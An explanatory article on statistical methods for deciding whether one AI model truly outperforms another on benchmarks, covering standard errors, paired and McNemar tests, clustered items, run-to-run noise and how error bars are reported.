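# Statistical methods for deciding whether one AI model outperforms another

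## What it means for one model to outperform another

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. Researchers give the same items to several AI models to compare them. In the simplest design, a grading program marks each answer right (1) or wrong (0) and averages the marks, so a model with 52 correct answers out of 100 scores 52%. Other benchmarks give partial credit or rely on human judges. The scores usually appear in a ranked table called a leaderboard, and readers tend to assume the top model is the best.

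These rankings have strongly influenced AI research. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) links a 25-year slump in the field partly to poor results on a 1987 speech benchmark from the US defence research agency DARPA. It links the revival to a neural network's wide win in 2012 on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), researchers still justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best existing score. Yet Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, observed that the industry prints the winning score in bold without necessarily testing whether the lead could be due to chance.

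### A two-point lead on 100 questions

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a small case. A benchmark has 100 true/false questions; model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. Suppose that each model always gives the same answer to the same question, so that a second run would reproduce both scores exactly. Chance still enters through the choice of questions. The benchmark's writers could have picked 100 others that were just as good. If A can answer half of all such questions, the number it gets right in a random 100 varies around 50 with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of

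√(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5.

B's count varies by about as much. Since both counts can easily move by 5, a gap of 2 is weak evidence that one model is better. Flipping a coin would also score 50 on average, so neither count shows that the model does better than guessing.

Statisticians have standard terms for this kind of reasoning. The **standard error** is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. A's score of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The gap between the models has a larger one, because both scores contribute error: √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. (That sum assumes that the two models' successes fall on unrelated questions. Real models tend to succeed on the same ones, and an item-by-item comparison can exploit this.)

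A **confidence interval** is a range built by a method that covers the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. With a reasonably large number of items, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval. For A's score it runs from about 40% to 60%, and for B's lead from about −12 to +16 points. The 95% describes the method over many samples rather than any single interval. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found that a high proportion of respondents overstated the certainty that an interval contains the true value.

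The **null hypothesis** is the assumption that there is no real difference, here that A and B would score the same over all the questions the benchmark might have contained. The **p-value** is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. For the two-point gap it is about 0.8, meaning that two equally good models would differ by 2 or more questions roughly four times in five. The p-value is not the probability that the models are equal. Researchers conventionally reject the null hypothesis and call a result statistically significant when the p-value falls below a threshold fixed in advance, usually 0.05.

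A **false positive** is concluding that B is better when the two models are equally good, and the 0.05 threshold limits the rate of this mistake to about 5%. A **false negative** is failing to detect a lead that B really has. **Power** is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. With 100 questions, power would be about 6% if B's true lead were 2 points, barely above the false-positive rate, and about 30% if the lead were 10 points. The lead would have to be around 20 points for power to reach 80%, the usual minimum according to Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*.

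### What "better" can refer to

The standard error of 7 points is the right one only for some meanings of "B is better than A".

If each model gives the same answers on every run, B is better on these 100 questions by 52 to 50, and no statistical inference is needed. Language models' answers usually vary between runs, however, and this variation (prediction noise) is the only uncertainty in a claim about a fixed set of questions. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards institute, uses the term "benchmark accuracy" for performance on exactly the questions included.

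Sometimes people care about the fixed list itself. Wang's examples are a driving knowledge test whose questions the authorities publish, and particular problems of great importance, such as P versus NP. The sampling of items is irrelevant in both. The fixed list matters in this way when a different set of items would not have served equally well. A different set would serve equally well for most benchmarks, since nobody needs a model to answer those particular questions again, but not for a driving test with a published list.

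The usual claim is therefore about a wider population of similar items. Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an unseen, infinite "super-population", and the average score over that population as the skill to be measured. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of the same work, describes the aim as separating skill from the "luck of the draw". The intervals are wider because they account for the choice of items (data noise) as well as the variation in answers. NIST calls this population average "generalized accuracy", and found on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The super-population is a convenient assumption, since benchmark writers seldom draw items at random from any real population, and the interval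 doesn't account for users asking different kinds of questions.

A claim that one model is better on most tasks needs a different unit of analysis, the data set rather than the item. Miller compares two hypothetical models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads on a mathematics benchmark (65.5% to 63.0%), while Dreadnought leads on a coding benchmark (86.7% to 83.6%) and a multilingual school mathematics benchmark (78.0% to 75.3%). Dreadnought leads on two of the three, but if each result were a coin toss, it would lead on at least two half of the time. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) counts each data set as one observation, however many items it holds, so the sample size is usually well below 30.

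Demšar's worked example compares two versions of C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, on 14 data sets. The version with a tuned setting did better on ten, worse on two and equally well on two. The Wilcoxon signed-ranks test ranks the differences by size, then adds up the ranks of the gains and of the losses separately. The sums were 93 and 12. With 14 data sets, the difference is significant at the 5% level if the smaller sum is 21 or less, so this one is significant. Averaging the differences over data sets would answer a different question, because one large gain can outweigh several small losses.

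In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt compares rankings over many tasks to elections in which each task casts a vote. A further weakness of these rankings is that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can change the order of the leaders, even though the leaders themselves have not changed.

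When a study reports that users prefer one model to another, the uncertainty comes from which people took part and what they asked for. Card and colleagues imagine two dialogue systems, A and B, with 65% of the population preferring B. A study of 100 people would find a significant preference more than 80% of the time, but a study of 25 people would find one only about 30% of the time. In the smaller study, at least 18 of the 25 people (72%) must choose B for the result to be significant at the 5% level, so every significant finding in B's favour overstates the true 65%.

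An underlying ability is even harder to determine, because nobody observes it directly. Analysts infer it with a statistical model that relates each AI system's ability and each item's difficulty to the chance of a correct answer, as NIST did for 22 language models. The statistical model's assumptions add uncertainty, and so does the way people will use the AI system. In another of Wang's examples, A has a 10% chance of success on every question, while B always succeeds on half of them and never on the rest. B's average is higher, at 50% against 10%. But where a reliable checker can pick out a correct answer from many attempts, as with formal proofs, A eventually solves every question and B still solves half.

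### Errors that no error bar shows

These calculations concern chance error, which raises a score in some samples, lowers it in others, and shrinks as the number of questions grows. Bias shifts the score in the same direction every time, so adding questions doesn't remove it. Suppose that A and B are equally good, with a true score of 50%, but that 4% of the questions leaked into B's training data and B gets all of those right. B's expected score is then 52%. With 100 questions, a two-point lead is too small to distinguish from chance. With 10,000 questions and the same share leaked, the standard error of the gap falls to 0.7 points, and the two-point lead becomes clearly significant even though the models are equally good.

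Leaks of test data are a practical concern for models trained on large parts of the internet. Hardt compares the problem to an exam for which a worse student has crammed, and suggests giving every model the same task-specific training before the test. Another remedy is to keep the test data from developers, as NIST does in an evaluation programme it opened in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

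Errors in the answer key also distort comparisons between models. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, pointed out that if a fixed share of test items carry random wrong labels, no algorithm can get its error rate below that share. With five wrong entries in a key of 100, a model that answers every item correctly scores 95. On a true/false test, the same five errors would also shrink a real lead of 10 points to 9, on average, because each one marks right answers wrong and wrong answers right. Errors that are not random can be worse, because they may favour a model that learned from the same faulty source as the key.

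A benchmark with clean items and a correct answer key can still measure the wrong thing. Short programming puzzles may rank models accurately on solving puzzles but badly on maintaining a large program. Researchers use the term construct validity for how well a test matches the quality its users want to know about. This is hard to judge by inspecting the questions. When NIST estimated how difficult each GPQA-Diamond question was for 22 models, the estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers had assigned.

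Some evidence suggests that such problems affect rankings less than scores. Hardt reports that researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs from scratch on ImageNot, a data set of noisy web material that they had made as unlike ImageNet as possible. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, but their accuracy figures differed. This is reassuring about older image classifiers, which competed on common training data, but much less so about language models, because their developers each choose their own training data.

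### Significant differences and large ones

A statistically significant difference can be small. Wang supposes that model A has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true/false questions correctly and model B a 61% chance. With one answer per question, the standard error of the gap is about 7 points, which is too large to detect the difference. With 1,000 answers per question, the standard error for those same questions drops to about 0.2 points, and the gap is beyond reasonable doubt, though it is still only one point. The gap would even vanish in use if each model answered by majority vote over many attempts, since both would then approach 100% accuracy. Wang concludes that researchers need a separate standard for effect size.

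That standard depends on the decision being made. A rise in accuracy from 98% to 99% halves the errors, which may justify changing models, whereas a rise from 50% to 51% removes one error in fifty. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing*, Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2018) complained that many papers used "significant" to mean "important" or "substantial", and asked their field to keep the word for its statistical sense.

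The opposite mistake is to read "not significant" as "equal". The interval for B's two-point lead ran from −12 to +16 points, so the result is compatible with no difference, but also with a lead for either model large enough to matter to any buyer.

### How the methods reached language models

Most of these distinctions are older than language models. In 1998, Dietterich set out nine statistical questions about classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories. They included whether one trained classifier beats another and whether one training algorithm generally produces better classifiers than another. Simulations showed that two widely used tests gave too many false positives in some situations. In 2006, Demšar addressed comparisons over many data sets, after a survey of papers from a leading machine-learning conference between 1999 and 2003 found that at most about half used any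 statistical procedure to compare methods overall. Research on language processing was slow to follow. Dror and colleagues found significance tests in 63 of 180 experimental papers at the field's main conference in 2017. Card and colleagues turned attention from false positives to statistical power in 2020. Miller applied the standard formulas to language-model benchmarks in 2024, and Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, developed the framework that NIST announced. An older classifier typically had one best prediction for each item, but a language model can give a different answer every time, so analysts now have to account for random variation in the answers as well as in the selection of questions.

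## Testing the gap between two models on the same questions

Suppose two models attempt the same 500 tasks. Model A solves 390 of them (78%) and model B solves 375 (75%). Comparing the results task by task gives four counts.

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 350 | 40 |
| A fails | 25 | 85 |

A's three-point lead comes entirely from the 65 tasks on which only one model succeeds. Analysts divide the lead by its standard error to decide whether it could be due to chance. The result depends on whether they calculate the standard error from all four counts or only the two percentages.

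### Standard errors for one score and for a gap

Miller begins with a single model. Let s₁, …, sₙ be its marks on n items and s̄ their average. If the items are independent draws from a wider population, the standard error of the average is

SE = √(Var(s)/n), where Var(s) = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²/(n − 1).

Var(s), the variance, measures how much the marks differ from item to item. The central limit theorem justifies the interval s̄ ± 1.96 SE, because averages of many independent draws roughly follow a bell-shaped normal distribution. When every mark is 0 or 1, the variance depends only on the share of correct answers, p, and the formula shortens to

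SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

This gives √(0.78 × 0.22/500), or 1.85 percentage points, for A and 1.94 points for B.

The short formula is valid only for right-or-wrong marks. Meta also used it for partial-credit marks in its 2024 technical report on Llama 3, and Miller notes that this tends to make the confidence intervals too wide. A mark of 0.5 is usually closer to the average than a 0 or a 1, so partial credit reduces the variance.

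The errors of two independent scores combine as

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²),

which is 2.68 points in the example. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives a z-score, here 3/2.68, or about 1.1. For significance at the 5% level, z must be above 1.96 or below −1.96. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from −2.3 to +8.3 points.

This unpaired test is the right one when the two models answered different random sets of questions. It is also the only test outsiders can run when two developers publish only averages and standard errors.

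### Why pairing helps

When both models answered the same items, an analyst can subtract B's mark from A's on each item and treat the differences, dᵢ, as a single set of marks:

SE_paired = √(Var(d)/n).

In the example, d is +1 on 40 tasks, −1 on 25 and 0 on the other 435. The standard error falls to 1.61 points, z rises to about 1.9, and the interval narrows to between −0.15 and +6.15 points, so the lead is still not significant but is much closer to it.

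The improvement comes from the last term of an identity:

Var(d) = Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B).

The unpaired formula omits the covariance, Cov, which is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same items. In the example, both models solved 70% of the tasks, but if their successes were independent, they would be expected to both solve 0.78 × 0.75 = 58.5%. The covariance is the difference, 0.115, so the variance of d is 0.172 + 0.188 − 2 × 0.115, or about 0.13, compared with 0.36 under the unpaired formula.

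Miller splits a model's score on each question into the model's long-run average on that question and a random part. The random parts of two models are unrelated, so the covariance between their scores comes only from their averages tending to be high or low on the same questions. If the benchmark happens to contain many hard questions, both models' overall scores fall and the gap between them changes little.

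Correlation is covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1. When the two models' marks have equal variances, pairing multiplies the variance of the gap by one minus the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. Miller's example gives the reduction as a third, but its variances of 1/12 each and covariance of 1/24 reduce the variance of the gap from 1/6 to 1/12, which is a half. Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models on popular benchmarks, which would shrink the standard error of a gap by 16% to 45%.

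Pairing can make the estimated gap between two models more precise without changing whether it is significant. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of 14 subjects. Pairing cut the standard error of a gap from about 1.57 percentage points to 1.28, which implies a correlation of roughly a third between two models' scores. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly with either method, before any correction for the number of tests.

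Readers who have only published scores can still make use of the correlation, because

SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation).

In the 500-task example, the three-point lead would be significant if the correlation were above about 0.67, but the actual correlation is 0.64. Miller asks developers to publish correlations and paired standard errors with their scores, which would save readers from having to guess them.

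### Counting only the disagreements

For right-or-wrong marks there is an even simpler paired test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Let b be the number of items that only A got right and c the number that only B got right. Then

z = (b − c)/√(b + c) = (40 − 25)/√65 ≈ 1.9,

with a p-value of 0.063. Items on which the models agree drop out. Adding a thousand tasks that both models always solve would shrink the percentage gap but leave this z unchanged.

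A small lead is stronger evidence when the two models rarely disagree. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports the disagreement counts for neighbouring models on a public leaderboard of 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions. In one pair, the leader won 32 questions and lost 20, a gap of 12 with a p-value of about 0.10. In another, the leader won 1,449 and lost 1,439, a gap of 10 with a p-value of 0.85.

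The z-score relies on the normal approximation, but an exact p-value is easy to calculate. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favour A as B, like a fair coin toss. The exact McNemar test, also known as the sign test, calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. With 65 disagreements, the probability that either model wins 40 or more is 0.082.

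The exact test and the normal approximation can differ more in small samples. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with 20 problems, of which a new method solves eight that the old one got wrong and fails one that the old one got right. The exact p-value is 2 × (9 + 1)/2⁹, or 0.039, while the normal approximation gives about 0.020.

The choice between the approximate and exact versions of the test can also decide whether a borderline result is significant. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, Google's Gemma-7B correctly answered 295 items that Meta's Llama-3-8B missed, and Llama correctly answered 249 that Gemma missed. Kotawala obtained a p-value of 0.049 from the approximation and 0.054 from the exact test. The two values are so close that falling on opposite sides of 0.05 means little. In Kotawala's simulations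 with 500 items, both versions had false-positive rates within about one percentage point of 5%, and the exact test had about three points less power.

A paired permutation test extends the same idea to partial credit. If the models are interchangeable, each difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. The analyst flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the total is at least as far from zero as the observed total. Suppose the differences on four essays are +0.5, +0.3, +0.2 and −0.1, for a total of 0.9. Only four of the 16 possible sign patterns give a total at least that far from zero in either direction, so the p-value is 0.25. The sign test, which ignores the sizes of the differences, gives 0.625 for three wins and one loss. With right-or-wrong marks, every disagreement has the same size, so the permutation test and the exact McNemar test give the same p-value.

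### Items that come in groups

All these tests assume the items are independent draws. Many benchmarks break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage or by translating one question into many languages. A model that misreads a passage may fail every question about it, and those failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to several independent ones.

Analysts call such groups clusters. Miller's clustered standard error for one model's score adds a term to the ordinary one:

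SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_{i,c} − s̄)(s_{j,c} − s̄) ).

Here s_{i,c} is the score on item i of cluster c. For every pair of items in the same cluster, the formula multiplies their differences from the average score, then adds up the products. A product is positive when both scores are above the average or both are below it. If the scores within a cluster are unrelated, the products tend to cancel, and the result is close to that of the ordinary formula. If they are always identical, each cluster counts as a single observation.

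For the gap between two models, the same method applies to the differences:

SE_paired, clustered = (1/n) √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (d_{i,c} − d̄) )² ).

Suppose the 500 tasks in the example were 100 passages with five questions each. In the worst case, A's 40 solo successes are all the questions on eight passages, and B's 25 are all the questions on five others. The standard error of the gap then rises from 1.6 to 3.6 points, and z falls from 1.9 to 0.8. A sign test on whole passages, eight against five, gives a p-value of 0.58.

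Miller measured the effect on three benchmarks using Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and MGSM contains 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

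The ratio depends on cluster size and on how similar the marks within each cluster are. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives a standard approximation from survey research, in which clustering multiplies the variance by about 1 + ρ(B − 1), the design effect. Here B is the number of items per cluster and ρ is the correlation between marks in the same cluster. Miller's ratios correspond to a ρ of roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H. DROP also has about 16 questions per passage, compared with three or four for RACE-H, so DROP's 9,622 questions provide about as much information on a model's score as 1,000 independent ones.

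The loss of precision can be much larger in benchmarks that generate many questions from templates. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, derives its questions from a limited set of rules. Its design effect is about 40, so several thousand questions provide only as much information as about 130 independent ones, and the 95% interval for a score of 75% widens from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points. Treating the questions as independent made the p-value for the difference between the top two models about three times too small. The top three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, were statistically indistinguishable.

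Results can also be clustered within a single item. To compare a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1, *MameLoshnLM* (2026) applied the exact McNemar test to individual tokens (words or pieces of words). Tokens from one sentence share a context, so errors may come in runs, which may make the p-values too small.

The ratios in the table are for single scores, and clustering can affect the gap between two models quite differently. A passage that is hard for both models lowers both scores and leaves the difference alone. Clustering matters for the gap when one model is better on some clusters and worse on others. Kotawala treated the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro as clusters and found a median design effect of only 1.9 for the gaps between neighbouring models. For one pair, however, it was 31.5, because the lead was concentrated in certain subjects. Accounting for clustering reduces the z-score of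 that 6.6-point lead from nearly 15 to about 2.6.

Kotawala counts a gap as resolved if it is at least 2.8 standard errors wide, which is stricter than ordinary significance. By this standard, four of the nine neighbouring pairs were unresolved without clustering and six with it. The number of unresolved pairs depends heavily on how clusters are defined. It was five when each subject was split in half and nine when questions were grouped by difficulty.

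The right definition depends on how the items came into the benchmark. Anthropic recommends clustering on the unit that the designers sampled, such as the passage. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites econometric work for the same view, that correlation within a group is not by itself a reason to cluster. If a buyer cares only about the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, they are a fixed list and there is no need to cluster by subject. If they stand for all academic subjects, the sample size is effectively 14 and the wider standard error is the relevant one. Even that error is likely to be too small, since the clustered formula needs many clusters to work well. *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum and reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% have an actual rate of 8% to 12%.

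Several answers from one model to the same question also form a cluster, so treating them as answers to separate questions understates the standard error.

### Galleon and Dreadnought again

Miller's comparison of two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, shows how much these choices can matter. Dreadnought leads on HumanEval (coding) and MGSM but trails on MATH (mathematics), so a reader who counts wins would choose Dreadnought. The z-scores below are calculated from Miller's standard errors and correlations, and positive values favour Galleon.

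| Benchmark | Items | Gap (points) | z, unpaired | z, paired | z, paired and clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | +2.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 | no clusters |
| HumanEval | 164 | −3.1 | −0.7 | −1.2 | no clusters |
| MGSM | 2,500 | −2.7 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −1.6 |

Dreadnought's lead on HumanEval is the largest of the three gaps but the weakest evidence, because the benchmark has only 164 items. Miller gives its paired standard error as 2.1 points, whereas the separate errors of 3.2 and 3.0 and the correlation of 0.64 imply 2.6, but the lead is not significant with either figure. On MGSM, pairing alone would strengthen the case for Dreadnought, but clustering the ten translations of each problem makes its lead statistically insignificant. Galleon's lead on MATH is the only one of the three that is statistically significant.

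Miller suggests that a careful analyst would therefore tend to draw the opposite conclusion from the casual reader. This slightly overstates the evidence. The results show that Galleon is better at MATH, but they are still compatible with Dreadnought leading by eight points on HumanEval and six on MGSM. A buyer who mainly needs code can therefore learn very little from this table.

### Overlapping intervals

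The gap between two models' scores can be significant even when their 95% intervals overlap, so the many readers who treat overlap as a tie are mistaken. This is true even for independent scores. Suppose both scores have the same standard error, SE. The intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 1.96 + 1.96 = 3.92 SE. But the standard error of the gap is √2 × SE, so the gap is significant at 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 SE. A gap between 2.77 and 3.92 SE is therefore significant even though the intervals overlap.

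Pairing makes the mistake worse. At a correlation of 0.5, the gap needs to be only 1.96 SE to be significant, and at 0.9 only about 0.9 SE. In Kotawala's MMLU-Pro data, one model scored 61.5% and the next 60.5%. Their intervals overlap (60.6% to 62.3% and 59.7% to 61.4%), and the unpaired z is only 1.45. But there were 352 questions that only the higher-scoring model got right and 242 that only the other did, which gives a paired z of 4.5 and a p-value below 0.00001.

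If two models' 95% intervals don't overlap, the gap between their scores is significant, provided the intervals are sound. This is because the standard error of the gap can never exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors.

Some researchers have tried to fix the visual test by changing the width of the intervals. *Contrasting Diversity Values*, an ecology paper, found in simulations that the overlap of 84% intervals best matched a 5% test. That works for independent samples, but no single width can suit every pair of models on a shared benchmark, because the correlation between the models' scores differs from pair to pair.

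### What the error bars show

Many charts draw error bars of one standard error (SE) on each side of the score instead of a 95% interval. In large samples, such a bar covers the true value only about 68% of the time. If the bars of two independent scores just touch, the scores differ by 2 SE and the p-value is about 0.16, so a small space between the bars is weak evidence that the models differ. Cumming, Fidler and Vaux (2007), in *Error bars in experimental biology*, say the space must be about one SE wide for a p-value near 0.05. They also ask authors to always state what their bars show.

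Even scientists who publish charts with error bars misread them. Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005), in *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, asked researchers who had published in journals to move two averages apart until the difference was just statistically significant. The 473 responses suggested that many didn't properly distinguish confidence intervals from standard error bars or see that it mattered whether the data were paired.

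In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, the computer scientist Ian Arawjo looked at recent AI evaluation charts and found that most of those with error bars used standard errors, often without a clear label. Google DeepMind reported accuracy plus or minus one standard error for a mathematics system. Scale AI, which runs several leaderboards, called its bars only a "range". Epoch AI, a research group, labelled its bars as standard errors in only two views of its interactive chart. The only exception Arawjo found was the evaluation organisation METR, which used clearly labelled 95% intervals.

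Anthropic labeled some recent results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Arawjo notes that readers can't tell from this whether the bars are standard errors or intervals. The wording also suggests that the calculation resamples a model's answers to each problem but keeps the problems fixed. If so, the bars include prediction noise but not data noise, and they are too short to support a claim about similar problems outside the benchmark.

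Arawjo recommends 95% intervals, preferably with shading that fades towards the ends so that readers don't treat the edge as a sharp cutoff. This would prevent many false claims that one model beats another. It wouldn't settle close comparisons, because wider bars overlap more often and overlap doesn't show that the models are equally good. For close comparisons, a better chart plots the gap between the models with its paired interval, as Cumming and colleagues advise for repeated measurements. *Confidence intervals for two sample means* suggests the same when only the difference matters.

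### What the software now provides

A paired test needs only item-level results, which evaluation software already records. Support for the test itself is less consistent. Inspect, a widely used open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), added clustered standard errors in February 2025, about three months after Miller's paper, according to its *CHANGELOG.md* (2025). Under the institute's *Best Practices for Evaluations*, every evaluation should provide at least an average and its standard error.

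Inspect's documentation page, *Scoring Metrics*, now also lists 95% intervals, including a version for right-or-wrong marks that stays between 0 and 100%. But Inspect's built-in uncertainty measures all describe one model at a time. The page suggests checking whether two models' intervals overlap, which is the weak check described above. Its clustering example sorts science questions by category, which may leave too few clusters for the formula to be reliable.

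*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a newer Python library, reads the output of two common evaluation programs and reports the gap between two models, its confidence interval and a paired p-value in one line. It offers the permutation test and McNemar's test, using the exact version of the latter when the models disagree on fewer than 25 questions. When questions are clustered, it resamples whole clusters to estimate the error. Another newer package, Kotawala's llm-power, calculates whether a benchmark is large enough to detect the gap in question.

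Another approach is a mixed model, a regression that estimates an effect for each AI model while allowing for random differences between questions. It can compare more than two AI models at once, and Mandujano Reyes shows that with two AI models and no clusters it gives the same result as Miller's paired test. However, the user has to specify the regression correctly. When Mandujano Reyes first included a term for the subject but none for the individual question, the standard error of a gap was 1.57 points, as if the data were unpaired. Adding the question term reduced it to 1.30.

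The guide to vitals, an evaluation package for R from the tidyverse project, contains a similar slip. It warns that ignoring the covariance between models can hide a real difference, but its first worked example gives three models the same questions and analyses the answers as independent rows, which discards the pairing. Only the second example, with three answers per question, includes a term for the question.

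## Run-to-run variation and the size of test a comparison needs

If models A and B attempted the 500 tasks again, some of their marks would change, and A's three-point lead might become one point or five. Researchers can make the comparison more precise by adding tasks or by collecting more attempts at each task. The better choice depends on where the chance error comes from.

### Data noise and prediction noise

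In symbols, Miller's split of a mark into a long-run average and a random part is sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ. With σᵢ² for the variance of the random part on item i, the law of total variance divides the variance of the marks into two:

Var(s) = Var(x) + E[σᵢ²].

Var(x) is the data noise, and E[σᵢ²] is the prediction noise, the variance of the answers to a single item, averaged over items. If the model answers each of n items K times and the analyst averages the marks, the variance of the overall score is

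(Var(x) + E[σᵢ²]/K)/n.

Averaging over K answers therefore removes prediction noise and leaves data noise untouched, while adding items reduces both.

In Miller's worked example, the probability x of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the items, so Var(x) is 1/12. A single answer to an item has variance x(1 − x), which averages 1/6 across items, so the total variance with one answer per item is 1/4. Averaging two answers per item reduces the total by a third, to 1/6, and averaging four halves it. The reduction can't exceed two thirds, because the 1/12 from variation between items remains. The standard error is proportional to the square root of the total, so it falls by only 18% with two answers per item and by at most 42% with any number.

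When a model answers a multiple-choice question in a single token, without reasoning first, analysts can use the probability it assigns to the correct token as its score. This eliminates prediction noise without repeated runs, but it doesn't work when the model reasons before answering.

Wang shows that prediction noise can be estimated more efficiently by calculating the variance within each question across runs and then averaging over questions. Researchers often take the standard deviation of the overall scores from several runs instead. With 100 questions and five runs, the variance of the per-question estimate is about 500 times smaller.

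### Why a lower temperature is not a remedy

A model's temperature setting controls how often it chooses less likely words. At zero it should always choose the most likely one. Lowering the temperature could therefore reduce prediction noise, but Miller advises against it unless the low temperature is itself the subject of the study.

Suppose the success probabilities on a true/false test at temperature 1 are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more likely answer, so probabilities above one half become 1 and the rest become 0. This removes the prediction noise but triples the data variance from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run is therefore exactly as noisy as before, and averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce that noise.

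Lowering the temperature can also bias the score. If the probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raises the expected score from 67% to 75% and increases the data variance about fivefold.

On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total noise stayed about the same.

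Temperature 0 doesn't make answers repeatable in practice. Rounding in parallel calculations and the way servers batch requests can change a token, and later tokens depend on it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the coding model DeepSWE-preview ten times at each of two temperatures. Its average score fell from 31.4% at temperature 1 to 20.4% at temperature 0, but the standard deviation between runs was 1.0 percentage points at both.

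### Wang's measurements

Wang used a method called all-pairs comparison to measure how large each kind of noise is on real benchmarks. It applies the paired test to every pair of models on a benchmark and splits the variance of each gap into data noise and prediction noise. The analysis covered more than 100,000 pairs of models and millions of answers. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, each model answered each question about 1,000 times. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues for models to fix, the public leaderboard had only one answer per model for each task, which was enough to estimate the total noise but not to split it.

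The total turned out to be predictable. For two models of similar accuracy p, each answering once,

Var(A − B) ≈ p(1 − p).

This is also the variance of one model's marks, so the paired standard error of a gap about equals the standard error of a single score, and a reader can estimate it from published scores alone. At 75% on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/500), or 1.9 points, and a lead must exceed about 3.8 points to be significant. Using this rule is equivalent to assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' marks, which is in the middle of the range that Anthropic reports.

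Wang argues that the rule holds because most questions are either easy or hard for all models of similar strength. If both models have the same success probability u on a question, and u follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, most questions have u near 0 or 1. The difference between the models' marks then has variance 2u(1 − u), which averages p(1 − p) over the questions. This explanation is incomplete because it attributes all the noise in the gap to prediction, but the rule also held on CRUXEval at low temperature, where data noise was larger. The rule works less well on multiple-choice tests when models score near guessing level. Wang studied only tests of correctness and did not adjust for clustered questions.

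At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, prediction noise usually exceeded data noise in paired comparisons. Pairing cancels much of the data noise but not the random variation in two separate sets of answers. Pairing and averaging therefore work best together, as Wang's figures show for a model with 50% accuracy on HumanEval (164 coding questions).

| Analysis | Standard error of the gap (points) | Gap needed for p < 0.05 (points) |
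|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

An earlier version of the paper put the first gap at 12 points.

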